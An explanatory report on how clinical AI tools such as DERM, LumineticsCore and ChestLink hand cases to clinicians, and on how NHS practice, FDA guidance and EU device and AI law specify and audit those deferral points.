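# Specifying and auditing the points at which clinical AI defers to clinicians in public health systems

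## What a deferral point is and who sets it

A deferral point is the stated condition under which an AI tool must leave a decision to a doctor, nurse or other clinician. Health services use AI to read scans and photographs, sort referrals and write up consultations. Many of these tools only inform a person, who then decides. A few settle some cases without human review, and for these tools the deferral point determines which patients' results a clinician will look at. Someone has to write the condition down, and someone has to check months later whether the hospital still follows it.

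### A mole in the urgent queue

DERM, made by the London company Skin Analytics, is software that assesses photographs of moles and other skin lesions. The NHS, the United Kingdom's public health service, has used it since 2020. Chelsea and Westminster Hospital's *West Middlesex University Hospital launches autonomous AI technology* (2025) describes the patient's route. A general practitioner (GP) makes an urgent referral for suspected skin cancer. The patient fills in a medical history questionnaire and attends an imaging appointment, where staff photograph the mole, typically with a smartphone and a clip-on magnifying lens called a dermoscope.

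The software then follows three steps, according to Skin Analytics' *Instructions for Use* (2026). It first checks that each image shows skin and is of the expected type, then rejects images that are too dark or blurred. Finally, it uses the remaining images to return a suspected diagnosis from a fixed list, which runs from melanoma, the skin cancer most likely to spread, down to "benign" (harmless). If a lesion fits more than one label, DERM returns the more serious one. The whole process should take less than 20 seconds.

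NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) describes how the label determines who acts next. NICE is the body that advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use. If the label is benign, the hospital discharges the patient from the urgent pathway with written advice on watching the mole, and no dermatologist (skin specialist) looks at the picture. If the label is cancer or pre-cancer, a dermatologist reviews the case remotely and decides what to do. The deferral point is therefore the boundary between the benign label and the cancer and pre-cancer labels.

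DERM analyses only the images, not the questionnaire, so a patient's written report that a mole has doubled in size since spring does not change the label. The software has no rule to catch such patients, but the hospital can add one.

### Four ways to divide the work

Some tools advise on every case. Moleanalyzer pro gives a doctor extra information for deciding whether to biopsy a pigmented lesion, and NICE left it out of its assessment for this reason. A hospital can use DERM in a similar way by having a clinician check each benign result before the letter goes out, a step the NHS calls a second read. At least on paper, these arrangements defer every case to a clinician, so there is no threshold for deciding which cases to hand over. The specification must instead state what the clinician has to do before accepting the tool's result.

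Other tools sort the queue, but clinicians still read everything in it. A radiology department might use software that moves head scans with a suspected bleed to the top of the list. The software decides the order in which scans are read and defers to the radiologist on whether there is a bleed. This can still harm patients, because a scan with a bleed that the software misses is left lower in the list, which delays treatment.

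DERM without a second read belongs to a different arrangement, in which the AI decides some cases and passes the rest to clinicians. An earlier American example is IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, which looks for eye damage from diabetes. Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy* describes it as the first device with US authorisation to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image. After a negative result, the patient is due another screening in 12 months. The deferral point matters most in this arrangement because it determines which patients' cases no clinician reviews.

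Finally, the AI can act on every case while a clinician reviews a sample afterwards. Suppose a hospital let DERM send its discharge letters and had a dermatologist re-read one in twenty of those lesions each month. The AI would not defer on any individual patient, because the letter would be sent before the dermatologist looked. The dermatologist would still control the rule, and could recall patients, change the threshold or switch the tool off. This is deferral only in a loose sense, so a specification that calls it deferral should also state the sample size, how soon the clinician reviews the sample and what finding stops the tool.

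Real services mix these. NICE wants regular monitoring of DERM's accuracy even where a dermatologist reviews nothing that the software labels benign.

### What can trigger a handoff

Deferral by case depends on each input, such as a poor image or a score in which the software has low confidence. When LumineticsCore gives no result, Digital Diagnostics' *Indications for Use* require staff to re-test the patient at once or refer them to an eye care provider. Of 117,824 lesions that clinics sent for assessment by DERM in 2025, staff could not capture a dermoscopic image for 1.0%, another 0.7% failed the suitability checks, and network faults prevented assessment of 0.2%. Skin Analytics states that these patients go to a clinician automatically.

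Deferral by category sends every case in a group to a clinician, however confident the software might be about any one of them. Pregnancy would be an obvious category for a tool that suggests medicines. DERM excludes patients under 18 and lesions that are under nails, on palms or soles, or already biopsied. These rules exclude far more lesions than bad photographs do. NICE cites company data from 2020 to 2023 in which about a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway were not eligible.

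Category rules are also harder to enforce. Software that receives only a photograph of a mole cannot tell that the patient is sixteen. Under Skin Analytics' *DERM Patient Information Leaflet* (2026), a health professional may check the exclusions beforehand, or patients may confirm for themselves that none applies. A category rule is therefore about as reliable as the person who checks it. Some exclusions cannot be checked beforehand because they depend on the diagnosis. DERM does not screen for certain rare cancers, such as Merkel cell carcinoma, but to apply that exclusion a GP would have to recognise the cancer before using the software.

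Deferral by consequence depends on what the decision leads to. A hospital might let a tool reorder a waiting list but reserve every prescription for a clinician. DERM's output can trigger a discharge letter, while a dermatologist still decides whether to remove a lesion. Discharge is an awkward case because only the patient is watching for problems afterwards, even though it looks like the milder outcome.

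Time can also trigger a handoff. In an emergency, a monitoring tool should call a nurse without waiting for another round of analysis. Urgency can also be a reason not to defer. An implanted defibrillator shocks a failing heart without asking a doctor because none could get there in time to decide. A rule about time should also cover breakdowns. If DERM is unavailable, for example, staff go back to ordinary remote or face-to-face review.

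### Errors, overrides and erosion

In DERM's instructions, a false negative is a malignant lesion that the software classifies as benign, and a false positive is a benign lesion that it classifies as malignant. A worked example shows why the two are so unequal. According to NICE, about 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be skin cancer, so 1,000 eligible patients on the urgent pathway would have about 60 cancers. The example assumes that the tool flags 95% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly labels 42% of the other lesions as benign (its specificity). The 42% comes from the company's economic model and is based on real-world use.

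| | Handed to a dermatologist | Discharged by the AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 57 | 3 (false negatives) | 60 |
| No cancer | 545 (false positives) | 395 | 940 |
| Total | 602 | 398 | 1,000 |

The 545 false positives lead to appointments, worry and some needless biopsies, but each of those patients sees a dermatologist who can correct the mistake. The three patients with false negatives get a letter instead, so their missed cancers are harder to catch. People seem to consider missed cancers the worse error. University of Bristol's *People want AI skin cancer checks to be safe* (2026) reports an experiment in which more than 2,300 GPs, patients and members of the public chose between hypothetical tools. Avoiding missed cancers mattered most to every group, and more to GPs than to the others.

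The example is roughly in line with what the NHS expects. A quarter of lesions are not eligible, so 398 discharges per 1,000 eligible lesions is about 30% of all urgent referrals, the share that NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* gives. Skin Analytics reports a much higher specificity for the current version, 77% on its own data. At that rate, the tool would discharge over 720 of the 940 harmless lesions.

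*NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the company's claim that DERM rules out skin cancer correctly 99.5% of the time. If this means the share of benign results that are free of cancer, the table's figure is nearly the same, at 395 out of 398. But a hospital that discharged all 1,000 patients unseen would be right 94% of the time. Where disease is rare, a high score of this kind is easy to reach, so the count of missed cancers is more informative.

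A second reader could then check the 398 discharges. An override is a clinician's decision that departs from the AI's recommendation, which here means keeping a patient the software would have discharged. NICE's outside assessors estimated that such a review could raise sensitivity from 95% to around 98%, so the reader would catch roughly two of the three missed cancers. The review may also produce many overrides. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) covers DERM's use at two NHS hospitals in 2021 and 2022. By NICE's account of its data, second readers overturned 40% to 50% of the cases that DERM had marked for discharge. In the example, that would mean 160 to 200 overrides to find two cancers. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different datasets and older versions of the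 software, and some of the patients kept presumably had something else worth treating. Still, a high override rate is weak evidence that the second read is catching cancers.

A low override rate is no easier to interpret. If the rate fell from 45% to 5% over a year, the reader might have learned, correctly, that the software is usually right about harmless moles. Or the reader might have developed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. This could happen in the example because only about one in 130 benign results is a missed cancer.

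A deferral point has eroded when checking declines but the written rule stays the same. The term "erosion" also covers staff bypassing the point altogether. *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (ai@cam, University of Cambridge, 2026) describes the end state, in which a person is still nominally responsible for a decision that the system has, in practice, already made.

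### Who sets the point

The manufacturer sets the broad limits through the intended use, its legal statement of what the device does, for whom and with whose involvement. DERM's intended use covers adults with suspected skin cancer, and its instructions allow a hospital to act on the output without any human review. Its manufacturer, Skin Analytics, also sets the default thresholds, aiming to catch 95% of melanomas and 90% of basal cell carcinomas, a common and slow-growing cancer. Both the company and the hospital must agree to any change in these thresholds.

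A regulator or an accredited assessor then decides whether the manufacturer may sell the device for that use. *Information on how AI is used in Health* (2025) explains that in Great Britain, independent Approved Bodies assess medium- and high-risk devices, and the manufacturer registers them with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). DERM holds a European certificate in Class III, the highest risk class. In principle, a hospital may refer more cases to clinicians than the authorised use requires, but not fewer.

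Within that limit, the hospital decides whether to keep a second read, what the letters contain and whether to accept ordinary photographs without dermoscope images. Accepting ordinary photographs alone sends far more patients to the dermatologist, even if no threshold changes. In the company's data, DERM labels 78% of benign lesions as benign when it has both kinds of image, and 51% when it has only ordinary photographs.

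NHS England, which runs the health service in England, suggests that a new site consider starting with a second read and move to autonomous use "once there is local confidence in implementation practices". It sets no numerical threshold for that confidence. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* ties it to good photography and an understanding of how staff apply the exclusions. It estimates that a trust (an NHS organisation that runs hospitals) with 10,000 urgent referrals would save about 900 dermatologist appointments and £60,000 by going without the second read. Vendor and hospital both gain from the move, which is a reason to want the evidence for "confidence" in writing. A hospital that openly drops the second read has changed its deferral point, but the point can also erode if readers simply stop doing the second read.

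These layers can set different rules for patients with black or brown skin. DERM's instructions advise caution for the two darkest of the six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, a standard grading of skin colour. NICE and NHS England, however, want a clinician to review these patients while researchers gather more data. Skin Analytics can automatically route them to a clinician, and estimates that this would affect 2% to 4% of patients, but it also tells hospitals that NICE's advice is guidance they can consider locally. How to define the group is also unsettled, because NICE's clinical experts would rather measure skin tone with an instrument than grade it on the Fitzpatrick scale.

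The clinician is the last to set the deferral point, and does so through habit. No document fixes how long a second reader looks at the ninetieth harmless mole of the afternoon. The people who control the deferral point are also not necessarily the ones blamed for errors. Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* quotes Medical Protection, an organisation that defends doctors, warning that clinicians could become a "liability sink", answerable for risks they cannot realistically manage.

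### Why public health systems are different

Deferral assumes that a clinician is available to take the case. NHS dermatology services receive 1.2 million GP referrals a year, about 60% of them for urgent suspected cancer. According to a 2021 national report cited by NICE, England had 659 consultant dermatologists and 159 full-time vacancies, and at least ten trusts employed no consultant dermatologist. In 2023/24, about 120,000 of the 650,000 people on the urgent pathway waited longer than the 28-day standard for an answer. A cautious deferral point adds to that queue and delays routine appointments for people outside it, such as patients with painful psoriasis. A private clinic with spare appointments can be equally cautious without delaying other patients' care.

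Central purchasing applies a threshold to more patients, which increases both its benefits and its harms. In October 2026, Stanciuc reported that NHS England's South East region was introducing DERM in all 18 of its trusts, covering another 9 million people, and that patients with harmless lesions would be discharged without seeing a dermatologist. If the whole country used the tool, and cancers were as common among eligible lesions as among the rest, each percentage point of sensitivity would mean about 290 more cancers detected or missed a year.

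National reporting should compensate for that scale, because one authority can in theory notice a pattern that no single hospital would. Manufacturers must report serious incidents to the MHRA, and staff and patients can use its Yellow Card scheme. But a cancer that the software missed may come to light months later with a different GP, who must link it to an old discharge letter and think to report it. HTN's *National Commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability* (2026) reports that respondents to the government's commission on healthcare AI complained of underreporting, inconsistent reports and colleagues who did not know the Yellow Card scheme existed.

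## What the FDA requires of software that advises clinicians

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, has no general rule on when clinical AI must hand a patient to a clinician, and its regulations set no score, confidence level or error rate that applies to every tool. The agency asks whether the software is a medical device. If it is, the FDA regulates it for a stated use, and the terms of its authorisation can specify the handoff for that product. Otherwise, the developer and the hospital decide the clinician's role.

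### Four criteria for staying outside device regulation

Congress drew the boundary in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets it. The FDA issued this guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January with a small correction. It is not binding, but it tells developers which products the agency expects to regulate. Clinical decision support, meaning software that gives information or recommendations to help decide on a patient's care, is not a device if it meets all four of these criteria:

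1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a system such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its purpose includes enabling that professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

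The rule on images and signals excludes many of the best-known AI tools. The test depends on the software's input, so DERM and LumineticsCore, which analyse photographs, count as devices however well they explain their results. Software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft report can go unregulated, but if it also analyses the scan, it is a device. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, while a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between the two.

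Software fails the third criterion if it advises patients or carers instead of professionals, or if it replaces or directs the professional's judgement. In the FDA's examples, a ranked list of treatments for an irregular heartbeat supports a doctor's judgement, whereas an alarm for suspected sepsis replaces or directs it. The exempt tools mostly work from records and published sources. They warn about drug interactions, remind doctors that a patient is due for screening, or match a diagnosis to a guideline.

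### What independent review demands

The fourth criterion is the nearest thing in these rules to a general statement about deferral. It assumes that a clinician decides every case, and it asks whether the software gives that clinician the means to do so. The FDA recommends that developers provide:

- the intended use, the intended user and the patients the tool is for
- the inputs the tool needs, how staff should obtain them and how good the data must be
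- a plain-language account of how the developer built and tested the algorithm, including whom the data covered and how well the tool performed
- information about the individual patient, including anything missing, corrupted or unexpected in the data.

Developers may meet the criterion in other ways, and some may need to test with users whether their approach works.

Two of the FDA's examples show that whether it regulates a tool can depend on the information the tool gives the doctor. In both, the doctor has enough time and training to assess the evidence. The first tool ranks cancer drugs by searching a database of clinical studies. It provides the full study reports, points out the studies that best match the patient, and shows the warnings from each drug's label, and it is not a device. The second ranks treatments for depression in much the same way but leaves out the full reports and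 the best-matching studies, and the FDA would regulate it.

A large training set does not make up for missing explanations either. In a third example, software suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, but the FDA still classes it as a device because doctors cannot see which parts of the patient's record it used or which variables drove the recommendation. They also lack details such as the mix of breast density and ethnicity in the data, which would help them judge whether the results apply to their own patients.

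These requirements cover the tool's design and labelling and do not measure what clinicians do. If a hospital bought a tool that meets the criterion, and a year later its doctors were accepting every recommendation within four seconds, the tool would still be exempt, because the criterion concerns what the software is intended to enable. The FDA's list helps a hospital write its specification, because a doctor who cannot see that a kidney result is missing cannot allow for it. However, a tool's compliance with the list does not show that doctors look at the information.

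### Automation and time pressure

When the FDA judges whether a clinician can review a recommendation independently, it considers the level of automation and how time-critical the decision is. It does so because of automation bias, which can lead a clinician to follow bad advice or fail to act because the software gave no prompt. The FDA holds that urgency makes both errors more likely. The guidance has no scale for automation, but it states that software intended for a critical, time-sensitive decision does not meet the criterion for independent review, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to examine the reasoning.

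The FDA illustrates the difference with pairs of similar tools.

| The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | The FDA regulates the tool as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events | Predicts the risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends a care pathway for acute back pain after an injury |
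| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation |

Both tools in the cardiovascular pair use the patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test called BNP, which indicates strain on the heart. For a 58-year-old smoker with high blood pressure, one tool estimates the general risk of a future heart attack or stroke. The doctor can compare the inputs with a guideline, ask about family history and discuss treatment at the next appointment. The other tool estimates the risk over the next 24 hours, so the doctor has to decide immediately whether to send the patient to hospital and will not read a validation study first.

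The inputs are the same and the calculation might be nearly the same, but the 24-hour version needs FDA review before it goes on sale. This division of labour makes sense, because the FDA leaves the checking to clinicians when they have time for it and wants evidence about the software in advance when they don't. The choice of inputs matters too. A tool that predicts general cardiovascular risk but adds genetic data of no established relevance is also a device, presumably because a doctor could not judge what the extra data were worth.

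The main criticism is that the FDA never defines "time-critical". The law firm Covington pointed out in January 2026 that the agency had left this question open since its previous guidance in 2022. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, found it unclear which prediction periods would let software escape review. The FDA's examples leave a gap between 24 hours and 90 days, so a developer whose tool predicts readmission within 30 days has little guidance. The FDA also treats predicting heart failure hospitalisation from daily readings as time-critical, without naming a period.

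A cut-off in hours would not entirely solve the problem, because the time until an event can differ from the time available for a decision. A high risk of stroke within a month, for example, might call for treatment today. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* blurs this distinction when it gives "within 24 hours" as an example of how soon a clinician must respond, whereas in the FDA's example the 24 hours is the period in which the event might happen. A hospital's own specification would be more useful if it stated how long the clinician has before the decision must take effect.

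Cooley also objects that doctors make urgent decisions throughout their work, and that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 paper from an aeronautics institute. One paper is weak support for a rule that determines which products need review, but the concern may still be valid, and researchers have since tested it with clinicians.

### When only one recommendation is appropriate

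Under the 2022 guidance, software generally had to give the clinician a list of options to stay outside regulation. If only one option was medically sensible, the developer would have had to pad the list. The 2026 version extends enforcement discretion to software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria. This means that the device requirements still apply, but the FDA does not intend to enforce them. The discretion covers, for example, a tool that suggests a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics.

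Tools that give a single recommendation still fail the third criterion for non-device software, as Gonzalez and Newberger explain, but the FDA is choosing not to regulate them. Cooley describes them as potentially "non-device" software, which goes further than the guidance. The result for developers is the same for now, but the agency can reverse its choice, so the legal position of a hospital that relies on such a tool could change without any change to the software.

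Covington notes that the FDA does not explain how a developer should establish that only one option is "clinically appropriate". This matters for deferral because someone has to rule out the alternatives. In one of the FDA's examples, diagnostic software may present a single diagnosis when the others are "highly improbable". If the software makes that judgement, the doctor must still review and finalise the diagnosis, but does not see which others it rejected. A hospital could reasonably ask the vendor to show the rejected diagnoses.

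The FDA revised the guidance without first asking for public comment. Marty Makary, then its commissioner, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Gonzalez and Newberger think the FDA's past oversight of low-risk software was sometimes too conservative, but they question whether the agency has put innovation ahead of patient safety. They warn that tools giving risk scores or likely diagnoses may endanger patients if nobody has properly validated them. No regulator checks an exempt tool's validation before sale, so the buyer has to.

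### Devices whose authorisation fixes the handoff

The FDA reviews the software it regulates according to risk. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) puts the number of authorised AI devices at about 1,450, most of them for radiology, cardiology and neurology. Most are in Class II, the moderate-risk class, and their manufacturers usually had to show that the product was substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can instead take the De Novo route, in which the FDA can attach special controls, which are binding requirements for every device of that type.

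In 2018, the FDA authorised LumineticsCore through the De Novo route to detect "more than mild" diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes, in adults not previously diagnosed with retinopathy. Patients with a positive result are referred to an eye care professional, and those with a negative result are re-screened in a year. If the image is unusable, the patient is re-tested or referred.

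Every possible output therefore has a next step. The authorisation also sets the threshold for referral, which a hospital might otherwise overlook. The threshold lies above mild retinopathy, so a patient with mild disease gets a negative result and waits a year. A service that wanted specialists to see those patients sooner would need its own rule.

The special controls for this type of software, in section 886.1100 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, require the manufacturer to measure how often the software detects disease and how often it correctly clears healthy patients, including under realistic conditions of use. The manufacturer must also supply training in taking good images and test whether the training works. The labelling must warn that the result is only a screening diagnosis and that staff must advise patients to get follow-up care. The regulation sets no minimum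 detection rate and no deadline for seeing a patient after a positive result.

Section 892.2080 defines radiology triage software as software that alerts clinicians to scans that may be urgent. The software may not mark a location on the original image or remove any scan from the reading queue. It must run alongside ordinary care, which remains the default for every case. A product that cleared normal scans without a radiologist would fall outside this definition and need a different authorisation.

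The controls for triage software require evidence that it triages effectively, for example by shortening the time before a clinician looks at an urgent scan. The labelling must describe situations in which the software may fail, such as poor image quality. These requirements do not ensure that clinicians promptly look at the scans the software misses, so a hospital needs its own limit on how long an unflagged scan can wait.

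In these examples, the FDA specifies a handoff without a general threshold by defining what the device may do and leaving everything else to people. This method works best when the device has few possible outputs.

### The 2026 discussion paper on generative AI

Generative AI, which composes text or other content in response to open-ended requests, is harder to confine in this way because nobody can list everything a medical chatbot might write and attach a next step to each answer. On 18 August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that asks for views on how to regulate such products. The paper is not guidance, even in draft form, and does not change any policy.

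It is unclear whether the FDA has already authorised a generative device. In June 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that the agency did not appear to have done so. However, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, cites an UpDoc product that the FDA cleared in December 2025. It describes the product as a conversational layer around a fixed protocol, under a clinician's supervision. The two sources may disagree about what counts as a generative device. Either way, a fixed protocol can contain a fixed deferral point even when the conversation around it varies.

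The discussion paper proposes assessing risk along two axes: how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences of an error would be. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four levels of independence. The software can only provide information, such as a score for future cardiovascular risk. It can direct an action, for example by strongly urging a patient to seek emergency care. It can act under a professional's supervision, or act fully autonomously.

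The seriousness of a patient's condition can outweigh how independently the software acts. Software that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat acts more independently than software that advises someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital. Yet Innolitics reports that the FDA places the chest pain advice high on its risk grid, even though that software only gives information. Among tools that take action, the agency considers prescribing for strep less risky than starting an order for clot-dissolving drugs in a suspected stroke. A hospital could apply the same reasoning when it decides which of a tool's actions to reserve for a clinician.

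The FDA suggests that adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction does not make it less directive. A conversation can also start with general information about a symptom and end with advice on what to do about it, so the agency is considering whether to assess risk over realistic conversations as a whole. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) connects this to the independent-review criterion, because the paper also addresses whether the user knows enough to judge an answer. Patients may be less able to do so than professionals, and generalists less able than specialists.

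The paper models its approach to testing on how the medical profession assesses doctors. Examiners cannot put every possible case to a trainee, so they test a range of competencies and then observe the trainee in practice. The FDA's version has two stages. The first is benchmarks, which are standard tests run without patients. The second, clinical confirmation, could range from a review of past cases to a prospective trial. An option between these is "shadow deployment", in which the software runs in a live clinic but staff do not see its output. Developers would test the finished product, not just the underlying language model.

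Innolitics lists ten groups of benchmarks. One covers calibration, uncertainty and clinical deferral, and would count false confidence on contested or outdated information as a safety failure. Another tests whether the software escalates emergencies, and penalises both missed emergencies and needless alarms. For software that carries out several steps on its own, the tests would assess whether there are human checkpoints before irreversible actions.

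DERM and LumineticsCore defer every case on one side of a fixed threshold, whereas a benchmark measures how often software defers correctly. If it does so in 97 of 100 test conversations, someone still has to decide whether the other three are acceptable, and the FDA's discussion paper does not settle that. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) notes that the discussion paper does not address how developers should derive the requirements behind a pass mark, and argues that this question should come before the methods of assessment. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Covington, 2026) adds that the FDA does not explain how much evidence each region of the risk grid would require, or how the grid relates to the existing device classes.

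The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Clinicians might review samples of real conversations, and manufacturers might repeat the benchmarks at intervals. Manufacturers could make some planned updates without a new application, under what the FDA calls a predetermined change control plan. Innolitics strongly favours the exchange and argues that studies before sale capture only one version of a product. It also stands to gain if more companies can afford to apply. Some failures of deferral would be found only after the product was in use, so patients' safety would depend on how quickly the monitoring found them. Lenz observes that the FDA has suggested similar exchanges before but has been reluctant to make them.

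### How doctors and industry responded

The consultation closed on 19 October 2026, and RAPS's *GenAI* reported more than 500 comments. Provider groups focused on responsibility. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that they want the FDA to hold technology companies accountable for the safety and performance of these tools because, they argue, the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The American Medical Association (AMA) has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation.

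The providers' argument is strongest for faults that a clinician could not detect, such as a change in a language model after an update. It is weaker for the local conditions of a handoff, because a developer can measure how often its software defers, but only the hospital knows whether anyone was free to take the case.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which represents businesses including device makers and health systems, supports the two axes but wants objective criteria for placing products on them. Without such criteria, it argues, two companies could classify similar tools differently. It also fears that sharp boundaries would encourage manufacturers to design around the categories instead of the risks. It prefers tests of specific tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs escalation, to tests of general "competency". The narrower tests would probably be more useful for specifying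 a deferral point, because they would show how the tool performs at handoff.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also asks the FDA to consider whether a qualified person reviews the output before anyone acts on it. That would be reasonable if the person actually checks. But if a manufacturer could claim lower risk merely because its instructions mention a reviewer, it could keep making that claim even after reviewers began checking less carefully. The FDA would need evidence that reviewers check the output in actual use, and the independent-review criterion for exempt software does not require any.

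*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported in early November that the agency planned to develop a policy. A government spokesperson had told MedTech Dive that the discussion paper would inform future guidance, which Covington said could take months or years. The FDA published a similar discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance documents came years later. In the meantime it set policy partly through decisions on individual products. If it does the same for generative AI, the first authorisations may establish how these tools hand patients over to clinicians before any general guidance does.

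## What EU law requires on human oversight of clinical AI

Unlike the FDA, the European Union has a general rule on human oversight. Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, requires companies to design high-risk systems, which include most clinical AI, so that people can oversee them in use. But the article does not specify which patients the software must pass to a clinician, and it applies to medical devices only from August 2028. A product's intended use, governed by an older law on medical devices, still mainly determines when it defers to a clinician.

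### Device law and Rule 11

The Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which has applied since 2021, covers software that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, prognosis or treatment. The regulation has no counterpart to the American exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can review. Rule 11 of Annex VIII sorts software into risk classes.

| What the software does | Class |
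|---|---|
| Informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment | IIa |
| Informs decisions that could cause serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery | IIb |
| Informs decisions that could cause death or irreversible deterioration | III |
| Monitors bodily processes | IIa, or IIb for vital signs where a change could mean immediate danger |
| Anything else | I |

Manufacturers can certify most Class I software themselves. From Class IIa upwards, a notified body (an independent assessor approved for this work) must examine the product before it can carry the CE mark and be sold across the EU.

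Rule 11 sets the class by the harm a wrong decision could cause. Its wording does not distinguish software that advises a doctor from software that acts alone, whereas the FDA's discussion paper treats the software's independence as a separate factor. A buyer therefore cannot tell from a Class IIb certificate whether a clinician has to look at each case.

The MDR's risk management rules address clinicians more fully, though indirectly. The manufacturer must first reduce risks through safe design, then add protective measures such as alarms, and only then rely on warnings and training. An instruction that a doctor should check every result falls in this last category. The manufacturer must also consider users' training and working conditions, so it should not assume they will have plenty of time if the product will be used in a crowded emergency department.

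### A chest X-ray tool that reports on its own

In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained a Class IIb CE mark for ChestLink, software that reads chest X-rays. When ChestLink finds no abnormality and its confidence is high, it issues the final report and no radiologist looks at the image. Every other X-ray goes to a radiologist.

The intended use allows the software to decide only that an image contains nothing a radiologist needs to see. Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 chest X-rays a month and ChestLink reports 200 of them as normal. Radiologists read the other 800, including many healthy chests that the software could not clear with enough confidence. If two of the 200 contain an early tumour, a radiologist may not see either image unless the patient comes back. These numbers are invented, and a hospital would need its own to judge whether the reduced workload justified the risk of missed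 findings.

The doctor who ordered the X-ray still decides on treatment, and might send a smoker who is coughing blood for a CT scan despite a normal report. This is a safeguard because the doctor knows things about the patient that the image does not show. But a GP usually receives the report and can do little to check how the image was read.

The boundary depends on the confidence level ChestLink must reach before it reports alone and on how the product defines "normal". The definition matters because some findings visible on an X-ray, such as an old healed rib fracture, may need no action. A hospital should ask the manufacturer for both details, because the phrase "no abnormality" doesn't specify either.

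EU law calls the intended use the "intended purpose" and determines it from more than the instructions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that the AI Act's definition also covers sales material, technical documentation, and the specific context and conditions of use. A brochure that promised to clear an X-ray backlog overnight could undermine instructions that require a radiologist to confirm each report. Hospitals must also keep to the stated purpose. A hospital that let software intended to assist radiologists report alone would be using the device outside that purpose. Under Article 16 of the MDR, an organisation that changes a device's intended purpose can take on the manufacturer's obligations.

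### The five capacities in Article 14

AI software is high-risk under the AI Act if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and a notified body must assess the device. The lawyer Nils Lölfing, quoted in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026), puts the threshold at roughly Class IIa. ChestLink, DERM and AI that regulates the dose in an infusion pump are all above it. The Act calls the organisation that supplies the system the "provider" and the one that uses it the "deployer". Here, these are usually the manufacturer and the hospital.

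Article 14 sets duties for the provider. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build these measures into the product, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or both. The provider must also supply the system so that the people overseeing it can do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

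The first is to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. A radiologist overseeing ChestLink would need to know which abnormalities it looks for and which patients Oxipit tested it on. Monitoring is harder, because a report that misses a tumour looks the same as a correct one, so someone has to re-read a sample of images to find the errors.

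Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. This applies particularly to systems that provide information or recommendations for a person to decide on, so the concern is greatest where a clinician nominally reviews everything. The provider only has to make this awareness possible, and could arguably do so with a training module and an on-screen warning, but neither would show that a tired clinician still catches errors.

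The next ability is to interpret the output correctly, using whatever tools are available. An outline around a suspicious shadow can help a radiologist see what the software found. Outlines are of little use when the software reports an image as normal, because it has found nothing to outline.

The fourth capacity is to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. A second reader overrides DERM by keeping a patient it would have discharged. A radiologist can reverse a normal ChestLink report only after something has drawn attention to it, such as a call from a worried GP.

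Finally, overseers must be able to intervene or to stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". For ChestLink, the safe state is presumably that all X-rays go back to the radiologists. The department in the example would then need enough staff to read another 200 images a month, and it may not have them if it cut posts when it bought the software.

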